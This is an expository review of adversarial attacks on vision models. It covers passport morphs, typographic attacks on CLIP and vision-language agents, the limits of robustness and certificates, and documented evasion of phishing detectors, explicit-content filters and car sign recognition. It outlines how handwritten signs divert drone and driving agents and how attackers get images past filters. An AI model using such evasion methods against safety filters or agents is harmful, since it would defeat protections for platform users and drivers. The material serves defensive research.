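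MagFace shows how an accurate matcher could avoid the paradox. In the idealised calculation above, a threshold can reject every morph and still admit every honest traveller if the highest genuine score is less than 1.41 times the lowest. MagFace came close to this separation. Its scores for morphs and genuine pairs overlapped little, and Kessler and colleagues concluded that a stricter threshold could greatly reduce the number of morphs it accepts. For ArcFace and the commercial systems, a stricter threshold would turn away many more honest travellers. When morph detectors were set to miss 10% of morphs, the one built on MagFace's embeddings also raised about half as many false alarms as the one built on ArcFace's. *TetraLoss* (2024) instead retrains existing matchers with morphs among the examples.

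### Models that learned to read

In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten note with the word "iPod" on an apple and showed it to CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match internet pictures with their captions. CLIP labelled the apple an iPod. Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, so learning to read had helped CLIP in training. A classifier that can't read might fail to see the apple behind the note, but the word on the note would make no difference.

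The attacker here needs only a pen and can choose which wrong answer the model gives. Waiting for a natural mistake works badly for a targeted attack like this.

Models newer than CLIP have the same weakness. In 2025 Justus Westerhoff and colleagues tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on photographs of objects beside misleading handwritten words. The words lowered accuracy, but less in models with a larger language component. Greater ability can therefore also help a model detect that the words don't describe the object. The consequences are more serious for agents, which may treat words in a scene as instructions. Luis Burbano and colleagues showed in the same year that misleading signs could divert agents designed for drones and driverless cars.

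CLIP's ability to read text contributes little to its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Lorenz Hufe and colleagues (2025) switched off the parts of the network that pass on written words. This made the model much harder to mislead with text and lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by less than 1%.

### A presumption with all else equal

Test error can fall while an attacker's chances rise, because the test set averages over many kinds of picture and an attacker can choose one kind. If kind k makes up a share p of the test set and the model gets a share r of it wrong, then

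$$\text{test error}=\sum_k p_k\,r_k\qquad\qquad\text{attacker's best chance per try}=\max_k\,r_k$$

where the maximum covers the kinds that the attacker can submit. Suppose one ordinary picture in 10,000 contains misleading words. An old model gets 5% of all pictures wrong, with or without such words. A new model that can read gets 3% of the others wrong but 90% of those with misleading words. Test error falls from 5% to about 3.01%, while the chance of fooling the model with a note rises from 5% to 90%. A test set of 10,000 pictures would contain about one that could reveal the problem.

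The new model's accuracy on other pictures does not cause its weakness. If its owner made it mislabel another 2% of them at random, the notes would work as well as before, and an attacker who used no note would have an easier time. In a face matcher, extra random rejections do keep out some morphs, but only because the matcher accepts fewer people of every kind. In NIST's comparison, the drop in accepted morphs from 39% to 4.8% protected the border, and the extra missed travellers were the trade-off.

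More test error can't improve security, whoever the attacker is, if a defence corrects none of a model's mistakes and adds some new ones. Every picture that fooled the old model then fools the new one too, so anyone who benefits from mistakes is at least as well off as before. In this sense, the claim of Gilmer and colleagues holds with all else equal. Real defences remove some mistakes and add others, and which of them matter depends on what attackers can submit. A designer who doesn't know this knows that the defence makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures, but not whether it improves security.

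NIST's morph-resistant algorithm is a counterexample to the claim as a universal law, but the claim holds up better as a presumption. The surrounding argument supports that reading, because Gilmer and colleagues accept that a defence may help against some attackers and hurt against others. They also ask researchers to state which inputs they expect and how much weight each kind of mistake deserves, which would be pointless if a rise in test error settled the question. The claim is about the harm done by degrading a given system, so it doesn't imply that any model with less test error is safer. A newer model that can read differs from an older one in more than its error rate.

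The designer of the morph-resistant algorithm can answer the presumption by naming an attacker who supplies their own passport photograph. For every 10,000 honest travellers, the algorithm turns away about 1,120 instead of 120, and a border agency may think this worthwhile. The answer fails if officials take the photographs themselves, which Ngan and colleagues note is the practice in Norway and Sweden. An attacker then has no easy way to get a morph into a new passport, so the agency turns away 1,000 more honest travellers in every 10,000 for little benefit. Ngan and Grother therefore suggest that gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries known to take photographs this way.

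Mistakes on honest users can also weaken security by changing what operators do. Ngan warned in 2020 that system owners might switch off a morph detector that raised too many false alarms. According to the 2025 guide, an airport that adds a morph detector to its gates may find that the gates reject too many travellers, and may compensate by making the face matcher less strict, which lets in more ordinary impostors.

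## Why robustness to one attack does not imply security

Developers who accept extra mistakes on ordinary pictures usually do so to gain robustness. Gilmer and colleagues' second claim is that this gain has no clear relationship to security unless defenders are certain what attackers can and cannot do. They argue this mainly by comparing the changes that a defence covers with the changes that an attacker can make.

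### When robustness limits an attacker

Let S be the set of changes that a defence covers and T the set that the attacker can use. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define an error rate under the worst change in S. Call it R(f;S) for a model f, so that robust accuracy is 1 − R(f;S). If the attacker starts from a random picture and will accept any wrong answer, their success rate is R(f;T). When T lies inside S, the worst-case calculation has already covered everything the attacker can do, so

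$$T\subseteq S\;\Longrightarrow\;R(f;T)\le R(f;S)$$

When T includes changes outside S, the most that follows is

$$R(f;T)\;\le\;R(f;S)+R(f;T\setminus S)$$

where the last term is the error rate under the changes that the defence does not cover. It can be as high as 100%, so robustness to S on its own sets no upper limit on the attacker's success. The developer doesn't have to know exactly what the attacker will do, but does have to know that the attacker can't do anything outside S.

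The invented numbers below show how often different attackers might succeed when S allows changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value.

| What the attacker can do | Position of T | Undefended model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit ordinary pictures | Inside S | 2% | 8% |
| Change each value by up to 4/255 | Inside S | 95% | 20% |
| Change each value by up to 8/255 | Equal to S | 99% | 30% |
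| Draw a line across the picture | Outside S | 60% | 70% |
| Make any change that leaves the content clear | Contains S | 100% | 100% |

The first row shows that an upper limit does not guarantee an improvement. S includes making no change, so the defended model's 30% limit applies to an attacker who uses ordinary pictures. That attacker still does better against the defended model than against the undefended one.

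In the last row, the attacker can do everything in S and more, so R(f;S) is a lower limit on their success rate, much as test error is for anyone who can submit ordinary pictures. Robustness to S is therefore necessary for security against this attacker but not sufficient, because attacks outside S may still succeed.

### Background pixels and drawn lines

Gilmer and colleagues tried two attacks from outside S on the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues. Many researchers had tried to break this classifier within its limit, an l-infinity change of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but none had succeeded. To model the harasser who has to keep a victim recognisable, Gilmer and colleagues required only that the altered picture clearly show the original digit.

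Their first attack changed only the background around the digit. They counted a pixel as foreground if it was brighter than 0.7 or within two steps of a pixel that was, and let the attack set all the remaining pixels to any value. The classifier's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

The second attack drew a line at a random angle across the picture and tried another if the classifier still gave the right answer. It took a median of six tries and needed no access to the model's design, parameters or training data. If all digits were equally easy to attack, each line would succeed about 11% of the time, roughly nine times the classifier's test error. An attacker whose account closes after one failure would therefore do much better with a line than with an ordinary picture. Gilmer and colleagues gave no figures for an undefended classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether the defence made lines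 more or less effective.

Tramèr and Boneh found how a classifier trained in this way resists small changes. Its first layer learns to ignore pixel values below a threshold of about 0.3. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are black, so brightening them by at most 0.3 doesn't affect the later layers. An attacker who can turn a few black pixels white easily exceeds the threshold, which probably explains why the background attack worked so well.

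The defender can't solve this by raising the limit until S includes these attacks. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the altered pictures were very far from the originals in any l_p norm. A norm ball large enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits, and a model that gave the same answer throughout the ball would get those wrong.

### Better in noise, worse in fog

Making a model robust to S can also make it worse outside S. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) studied this by splitting pictures into frequencies. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves are broad changes in shade across the picture, while high-frequency waves vary from one pixel to the next and make up fine detail and grain.

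Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, always with the same l_2 norm, and recorded the error rate at each frequency. An undefended model was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the model much more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the lowest ones. When they instead added random noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the undefended model's error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained model.

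Fog mostly changes the low frequencies of an image, while grain has much more high-frequency content. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with several kinds of damage, averaged over five severity levels. AutoAugment applies a varied mix of transformations to the training images.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
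| Shot noise (grain) | 67.7% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Average of 15 kinds of damage | 77.3% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 44.2% in the most severe fog, and from 85.7% to 55.3% with the most severe loss of contrast. Although fog isn't an attack, an intruder can wait for a foggy night, when a camera that resists tiny pixel changes may be easier to get past than an ordinary one.

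Training on changes that resemble the attacker's may not help either. Yin and colleagues generated random noise with the same strength as fog at every frequency and trained a model on pictures with this noise added. The model became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a model can fairly easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because natural pictures carry most of their information in the low frequencies.

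AutoAugment did best on average, although its designers had tuned it only for accuracy on clean images and Yin and colleagues had removed the transformations that alter brightness and contrast. It beat ordinary training on 14 of the 15 kinds of damage. This is encouraging for developers concerned about weather and bad cameras, but it is weak evidence about security, because the damage was random and an attacker can search for a model's weaknesses. Yin and colleagues found that adding a single strong wave pattern to ImageNet pictures could reduce accuracy to below 10% while leaving the content recognisable. An attacker could do this in one upload without knowing anything about the model.

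### Defences that conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some cases, no model can withstand two kinds of attack at once. They used the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one reliable feature, equal to +1 or −1, and many weak ones. Suppose again that there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 toward the correct class.

One attacker may change every number by up to 0.06, which reverses the weak features but hardly affects the reliable one. A second attacker may make any changes whose sizes add up to at most 2, which is a limit on the l_1 norm. This attacker can reverse the reliable feature by changing only that feature. Spreading the same total change over the weak features would shift their average by only 0.0002.

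Now suppose the first attacker alters examples labelled +1 and the second alters examples labelled −1. Both produce examples whose reliable feature usually points to +1 and whose weak features lean towards −1. The two groups follow exactly the same distribution, so a classifier can only be right about one group as often as it is wrong about the other. The same is true with the labels swapped, and therefore

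$$R(f;S_\infty)+R(f;S_1)\;\ge\;1$$

for every classifier f. The average of the two error rates is at least 50%, which is no better than giving the same answer every time. Tramèr and Boneh caution that real data is much more complicated and that their proof need not apply to it.

The conflict was milder in their experiments on real pictures. They trained digit classifiers to withstand l-infinity changes of up to 0.3, rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels, or both kinds of change. The table gives the classifiers' robust accuracy. In the last column, the attacker may use whichever kind of change works on each picture.

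| Trained against | Pixel changes | Rotations and shifts | Whichever works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pixel changes | 91.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Rotations and shifts | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| Both | 89.6% | 85.6% | 83.8% |

Training against only rotations or only pixel changes gave almost no protection against the other. Training against both gave good protection, though accuracy was a few points lower on each. But a defence against both doesn't automatically cover mixtures of them, such as half the permitted rotation combined with half the permitted pixel change. Mixed attacks reduced the robust accuracy of the model trained against both from 83.8% to 62.6%, and that of a similar CIFAR-10 model from 65.7% to 56.0%.

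Digit classifiers trained against l-infinity, l_1 and l_2 perturbations together reached a robust accuracy of only about 50%, partly because of the threshold in their first layer. The attacks used in training follow the gradient of the loss, which is zero below the threshold. The models therefore seemed to resist l_1 and l_2 attacks during training, but gradient-free attacks defeated them.

### When the right answer changes

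The upper limit that robust accuracy sets on an attacker inside S also depends on no change in S altering what the picture shows, because R(f;S) compares the model's answer with the label of the original picture. If a permitted change turns a 3 into a 5, a model that still answers "3" counts as robust. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* therefore describes robust accuracy as a measure of stability, not correctness.

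Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that networks are too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too insensitive to some relevant ones. They could alter the class content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet picture without changing a network's internal activity. Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that training for l_p robustness makes this insensitivity worse.

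An invariance attack changes the true content of a picture while the model's answer stays the same. For instance, someone might start with an innocent picture that a filter accepts and alter it until people can read a forbidden message in it.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, automated such attacks on handwritten digits. For each of 100 test pictures, their program slightly rotated and shifted pictures of other digits and chose the one closest to the original. It then made the original as similar to this picture as the norm limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

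To find out which changes had worked, Tramèr and colleagues asked 40 people to label 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. They counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. At an l-infinity limit of 0.3, 21% of the automatic changes succeeded. At 0.4, 37% of the automatic changes succeeded, as did 88% of those made by hand.

They then tested several models on the digits that people now read differently. At the 0.3 limit, an undefended model agreed with the new human labels 33% of the time, while a model adversarially trained for that limit never did. At 0.4, the undefended model agreed 51% of the time, while a robust model called Binary-ABS agreed 8% of the time. The samples were small, especially at 0.3, but every robust model did worse than the undefended one.

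One model had certified robustness, with a proof that for 87% of test digits, no l-infinity change of up to 0.4 could make it give a wrong answer, judged by the original labels. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as good as guessing. The proof was correct, but the model often kept its answer when it should have changed it.

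Invariance attacks within the limit are currently a problem mainly for digits, because researchers have achieved robustness to such large changes only on digits. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is much smaller. But some defences have aimed at 32/255, and Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of that size can turn a CIFAR-10 image into one of another class.

Choosing a better limit can't fully solve the problem, because changes of the same size can have very different effects. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions* uses a photograph of a rose hip as an example. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours can each change the photograph by an l-infinity distance of 240/255 and leave the rose hip recognisable. Another change of the same size produces an image of a different object, so any l-infinity limit that allows the first three changes also allows this one.

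A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying the pictures. Under such a measure, pictures of the same class would always be closer together than pictures of different classes, so a program could classify any new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

### What a certificate guarantees

*Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general objection to certificates. A certificate establishes that the model's answer can't change within a certain distance of the input, but that answer may still be wrong.

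One common method, randomised smoothing, works as follows. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and has the model classify them all. It returns the most frequent answer. If E₀ is a cautiously low estimate of that answer's share of the copies, and E₁ a cautiously high estimate of the runner-up's share, then no change with an l_2 norm below

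$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(E_0)-\Phi^{-1}(E_1)\right)$$

can alter the answer. As before, Φ⁻¹ comes from the standard bell curve.

Cullen and colleagues imagine a classifier that ignores the picture and always gives the same answer with a share of 0.75. If the remaining 0.25 goes to one other class, the formula gives a radius of about 0.67σ for every picture. The classifier therefore certifies every picture, even though it is right only 10% of the time when there are ten equally common classes.

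Real models are not this bad, but the example shows why a certificate can't reveal an attack. Suppose someone alters a forbidden picture so much that a filter classifies most of its noisy copies as innocent. The filter then accepts the picture and certifies the answer. The certificate only means that a further small change would not reverse the mistake.

Researchers avoid this problem in experiments because they know the true labels and can count only the certificates for correct answers. The resulting score is a valid lower bound on how often some attackers fail. If 60% of test pictures have both a correct answer and a radius above r, an attacker who starts from a random picture and can't change it by more than r will fail at least 60% of the time, provided that the change doesn't alter the true content. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate guarantees a constant answer against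 an attacker who stays within its radius. But an operator of a deployed model doesn't know the true labels, so can't tell which certificates belong to correct answers.

Certificates also depend on the norm. For a picture with d values, an l_2 certificate of radius r covers l-infinity changes only up to r/√d. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so an l_2 radius of 0.5 covers changes of about 0.009 per value, or 2.3/255. To cover the usual l-infinity limit of 8/255, the l_2 radius would need to be about 1.74. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers who see them, because they show which changes are too small to work. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

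Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can improve security, but they expect many users to misunderstand the word "guarantee", neglect other protections and end up with "security theater". They support this prediction mainly by comparison with privacy guarantees that companies have used as advertising. Their technical points hold even if users are more careful than they expect.

### When robustness carries over

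Robustness to one kind of change sometimes protects against others, and the best evidence comes from noise. The adversarially trained model that Yin and colleagues tested did much better than the undefended one under shot noise and glass blur, although it had trained on neither. Ford and colleagues' account of errors in noise is a reason to expect the improvement under shot noise wherever the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat.

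Robustness can also carry over from one norm to another. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 model only against l_1 changes and then attacked it with l-infinity changes of up to 4/255. It classified 53.4% of the pictures correctly, compared with 0% for an undefended model and 71.0% for one trained against that attack. Blending two kinds of change also helped the attacker less when both were l_p perturbations. For a model trained against l_1 and l-infinity changes, blending the two reduced robust accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh proved that blending these changes gives the attacker no advantage against a linear model, and networks are close to linear near ordinary pictures.

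These results rule out the strongest reading of the second claim, that robustness to S is never evidence about anything outside S. They are weaker evidence against what Gilmer and colleagues wrote, which was about defenders who don't know what the attacker can do. In Yin and colleagues' full results, adversarial training raised average accuracy, but it improved accuracy on only 8 of the 15 kinds of damage and reduced it on the other 7. A developer who expects grainy pictures can count on an improvement, but one who doesn't know what to expect can't tell in advance whether the defence will help.

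Robust classifiers do not handle noise better on every dataset. When Ford and colleagues added strong random noise to handwritten digits, an undefended classifier got 96.9% right and Mądry and colleagues' robust classifier got 78.2%. With noise that instead corrupts individual pixels at random, the figures were 81.4% and 27.5%.

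## What attackers of deployed vision systems do

Developers who don't know what attackers can do may learn some of this by watching them. Researchers have collected pictures and web pages that criminals used against filters in use, asked companies which attacks they have faced, and tried published attacks on ordinary cars. Every such collection leaves out some attacks, and subtle ones are among the easiest to miss.

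### Fake login pages

A phishing page imitates a well-known company's website to steal visitors' passwords. Some security companies look for these pages with neural networks that compare a screenshot of the page with pictures of real sites, so the phisher has to evade an image classifier.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined whether criminals use the attacks in the research literature, which calculate how to change each pixel to raise a model's loss. The researchers found no such attack in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They then obtained data from a security company on about 9,000 phishing pages that its detector had been unsure about in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything the detector had trained on. The researchers examined a small number of the others by hand and found decades-old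 tricks, such as stretching a logo or writing a company's name in a different style. Most of the detector's failures came from "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had calculated a perturbation.

The 9,000 pages are a biased sample because of how such detectors work. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that scores how closely a page resembles each brand it knows and takes the highest score. If that score is high and the page isn't the real site, the detector blocks it. If the score is low, the detector treats the page as harmless. Only pages with middling scores go to human analysts. A phisher who calculated a perturbation would aim for a low score, and analysts would never see a page that got one, so their queue is a poor place to look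 for such perturbations.

Draganovic and colleagues received hundreds of pages from such a queue and judged most of them poorly made. They showed a selection to 126 people who did not know the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised others as fake. A phisher gains nothing from a page that evades the detector if visitors recognise it as fake, so the phisher's main constraint is what people will believe.

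In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested published detection methods on 451,514 pages reported to an industry body between 2021 and 2023, and reviewed 6,000 failures by hand. For the four methods that match logos, between 35% and 76% of the failures involved a visible difference from the real page. The logo might be missing, have a new colour or background, or be an old version. An old logo isn't necessarily a trick, since the phisher may have copied an old page.

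In the other failures, the logo looked much like the real one. Ji and colleagues thought some of these logos could be subtle manipulations, because most had similarity scores just below the detectors' thresholds. This is weak evidence, since a harmless near miss would also score just below the threshold. Most of the logos they measured also scored above 4 decibels on a standard measure of picture similarity, but a picture can score 4 decibels when its pixel values typically differ from the original's by 63% of the full range. If no pixel value changed by more than 8/255 of that range, the score would be at least 30 decibels.

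Many failures resembled ordinary test error more than the results of sophisticated attacks. Phishpedia, a phishing detector, compares logos with a reference list of 3,064 pictures. When Ji and colleagues added 103 more, the share of phishing pages it caught rose from 74.5% to 88.0% for the brands it covered.

They also compared easy changes with calculated ones, using fake login pages for 110 brands at misspelled web addresses. Phishpedia caught 68% of the pages when the logo was unaltered and 59% after small calculated perturbations. It caught only 18% when the logo had a new colour and 11% when there was no logo. A page without a logo may convince fewer visitors, but a phisher who can recolour the logo has little reason to calculate a perturbation.

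This collection is biased toward page designs that were used many times. The industry body listed 15.7 million addresses, and the researchers' program could open 6.1 million of them. The researchers then kept only groups of similar pages with more than 20 screenshots, so a careful page that a criminal built for one victim would not appear in the data.

### Altered pictures in illicit advertising

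*Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studied pornographic pictures that advertise illicit products on Chinese social media, where platforms forbid them. Among about 4.04 million pictures from Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, it identified over 4,000 altered to get past automatic filters.

An advertiser's picture must tell customers how to get in touch, so the researchers' search tool first kept only pictures containing text or a QR code. The picture must also remain attractive, so some explicit part has to stay fairly clear. The tool therefore found each person in the picture and checked that region separately for explicit content, which left out much of the distortion elsewhere. Finally, it submitted the explicit pictures to four widely used detectors, including Google's and Baidu's, and kept those that at least one detector missed.

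The alterations were easy to see. Advertisers added noise or texture, blurred or covered parts of the picture, or turned it grey to defeat detectors that look for skin colour. One picture showed different content on a white background than on a black one. All four detectors missed 35.6% of the collection. Yuan and colleagues examined the one detector whose design was public and found that the distortions spoiled the outlines its first layer extracts.

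The collection contains only pictures that had already fooled at least one detector, so the 35.6% is not the advertisers' success rate. The collection also lacks pictures that the platforms removed before the search and any that fooled the researchers' own tool. The search would have found a nearly invisible perturbation if it fooled one of the four detectors but not the tool, so the study is some evidence that such perturbations were rare among these advertisers. However, the search would have missed a perturbation that worked on all five systems.

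The advertisers could also get around limits on attempts. Yuan and colleagues traced the pictures to 3,552 accounts, roughly one for each altered picture, and 1,676 of these belonged to legitimate users whose logins had been stolen. Closing accounts after a few violations does little to deter someone who has a supply of stolen ones. Any estimate of how many failed attempts an attacker can make depends on what a new account costs, which a filter's designer may not know.

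### What companies report

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 24 said that somebody had circumvented their AI systems or workflows. Five described attacks on machine learning, but most of the descriptions were too vague to classify or concerned data breaches and other familiar security problems.

Two of the five cases involved tampering with training data. In one, workers who labelled data felt threatened by automation and sabotaged the labels. The other three involved inputs that caused a finished model to make mistakes. One participant described job applicants who sent spam to improve their chances. Two described recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, but doubted that anybody had caused them intentionally. The job applicants are therefore the survey's only clear case of people deliberately misleading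 a finished model, and that case did not involve images.

Elsewhere in the survey, a participant described a black-box attack carried out by hand, in which users tried different comments to learn what set off a spam filter, then shared the results.

Participants who considered adversarial examples irrelevant to their work mostly said that an attacker couldn't access the inputs, or that their use of AI ruled the attack out. Others doubted that anyone would bother. If outsiders really can't supply inputs, they can't exploit the model's ordinary mistakes or its fragile features.

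The survey probably over-represents people with an interest in attacks. Grosse and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and online groups, including one devoted to a toolbox for adversarial robustness, and nine people declined because they knew too little or found the topic irrelevant. However, participants could not report attacks they had failed to notice. Only about 6% of them worked for organisations in computer vision, so the results provide little evidence about image classifiers. An interview study, *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), found evidence of semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems in use.

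Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model on its own, while companies use it inside a larger pipeline. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers. The first layers, not all of which use machine learning, stop attacks at scale, such as long series of test queries. The system uses deep networks mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. It also doesn't respond immediately, so spammers may not know which of their actions triggered a response. In the black-box attacks in the research literature, the attacker needs an answer to each query before choosing the next one.

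Those attacks also don't account for the time people spend on them. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-placed team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. For a criminal in a hurry, the third-placed team's method may be better. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from leading security conferences, and found that only three gave a cost in money and none measured human effort.

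### Traffic signs and commercial cars

None of these studies documented a criminal altering a traffic sign to fool a car. Researchers have tried it themselves, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently fool one commercial system in real driving conditions.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a car's software, and tested them on four recent car models from leading brands. Carmakers keep their software secret, so they designed each sticker to fool one of two public models and then tried it on the cars. Two cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, including one that could do both. This gave five combinations of car and sign, and 30 tests in all, each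 repeated three times.

| Attack | Success in the original paper, on models it was not designed for | Successful tests on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the best published results failed on every car, even though it had previously fooled a commercial vehicle. Success on one car is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on others.

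The low average also understates the risk to drivers of one model. Both successes were against the stop-sign recognition of the same car, and each worked in all three runs. Six stickers were enough to find two that fooled this car reliably. An attacker who owned one, or rented one as the researchers did for some of their tests, could practise in a car park and then use only a sticker that worked. The low success rate would still protect someone whose car the attacker had not been able to test.

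Wang and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to a design feature they call spatial memorisation. They showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign. These cars had stored its type and position, and deleted that record only after passing the spot.

A sticker that hides a sign must therefore work at every moment when the car could recognise it, since a single recognition is enough. An attacker who puts up a fake sign has the opposite advantage and needs only one success. If there are n such moments, and each attack works with probability p at each of them independently, then

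$$\Pr[\text{hide a sign}]=p^{\,n}\qquad\qquad\Pr[\text{make a fake sign appear}]=1-(1-p)^{n}$$

With 10 moments and p at 90%, the first attack succeeds 35% of the time and the second nearly always. At 50%, the chances are 0.1% and 99.9%. The true gap is smaller because moments on a real road aren't independent: a sticker that works at 20 metres will probably also work at 19. But when Wang and colleagues took the feature into account, some attacks that had scored about 50% to 90% by the usual measure dropped to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

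The memory changes the outcome of an attack without making the classifier any more robust. It should also help with ordinary mistakes, since the car can miss a sign in most frames and still obey it, but a single false recognition will last longer. The memory can't explain all of the results, because the car that was fooled had it and the car without it resisted every sticker. Wang and colleagues present it only as one possible major factor.

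They ran their tests at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands, so "at least" overstates what the tests support.

### Which constraints the attackers had

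The table compares the documented attackers with the five action spaces that Gilmer and colleagues proposed. It also includes the travellers who obtained Slovenian passports with blended photographs and the pirates who stream paid sport, whose methods Gilmer and colleagues had already seen in use.

| Attackers | What the picture has to do | Closest action space |
|---|---|---|
| Pirates | Let viewers follow the match | Content-preserving perturbation |
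| Illicit advertisers | Attract customers and give contact details | Content-constrained input |
| Phishers | Persuade some visitors that the page is real | Non-suspicious input |
| Travellers with morphs | Resemble two people well enough for a border guard | Non-suspicious input |

None of these attackers had to hide their changes from someone comparing the picture with the original. Phishing victims rarely have the real page open beside the fake, and a border guard has never seen the two photographs behind a morph. The advertisers' customers can see the blur and don't mind it. Gilmer and colleagues relied mainly on imagined scenarios when they questioned the rules that defence papers usually set for attackers. These cases support their doubts with evidence from actual crime.

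The presumption against defences that raise test error depends on having some reason to expect attackers to exploit ordinary mistakes. The phishing studies provide one, because many pages got through only because the detector's training data contained nothing like them. The advertisers support the presumption less, since they alter their pictures on purpose.

For the second claim, about robustness, a single blurred advertisement with half the picture covered proves that attackers can go beyond any small norm ball. But no number of observed attacks can prove that attackers are unable to go beyond what a defence covers, because they may have options they have not yet used. To establish that, a defender needs something that physically or legally prevents other inputs, such as a passport office taking every photograph itself.

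### Attacks that nobody notices

If researchers notice visible attacks more often than subtle ones, their collections will contain too few subtle ones. Let s be the true share of subtle attacks among all successful ones, and let d with a subscript be the chance that researchers find an attack of each kind. The share of subtle attacks in their collection is then

$$\frac{s\,d_{\text{subtle}}}{s\,d_{\text{subtle}}+(1-s)\,d_{\text{visible}}}$$

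A small sample of known attacks may contain no subtle ones even if many subtle attacks occur. Suppose that a fifth of successful attacks are subtle, and that researchers find 1% of the subtle attacks and half of the visible ones. Only about 0.5% of the attacks they find will be subtle, and a random sample of 100 of these finds will include no subtle attacks about 61% of the time. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real chances of detection.

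Experts may not be able to tell from an image how it was made. A slightly distorted logo could come from a calculation, a careless screenshot or a phisher's trial and error. Apruzzese and colleagues write that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)", and call for forensic methods that could determine whether they do.

Attackers' incentives, as well as the failure to find subtle attacks, suggest that such attacks are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works, and the studies of phishing and advertising show that easy methods do work. A criminal who can get a picture past four detectors by blurring it would gain little from a perturbation that takes more skill. This argument is weaker for attackers who must go unnoticed for a long time, because their victims may notice a visible change and respond to it.

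Attackers' methods also depend on the defences in use at the time. Illicit advertisers used grey pictures because filters relied partly on skin colour. If the filters improve, the advertisers will have a reason to try other methods, and records of their past methods will be a poorer guide to what they do next.

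## Choosing a model when the attacker is uncertain

Past attacks are an imperfect guide to future ones, but a developer still has to choose a model. If they follow Goodfellow's advice to approximate the conditions of actual use, the choice depends on how common attacks will be.

### The break-even frequency

Suppose that attackers, all using the same known method, supply a share p of the pictures a model receives. A defence lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by c percentage points and raises accuracy on the attackers' pictures by g points. Over all pictures, it loses (1 − p)c points and gains pg. The gain is larger than the loss if p exceeds

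$$p^{*}=\frac{c}{c+g}$$

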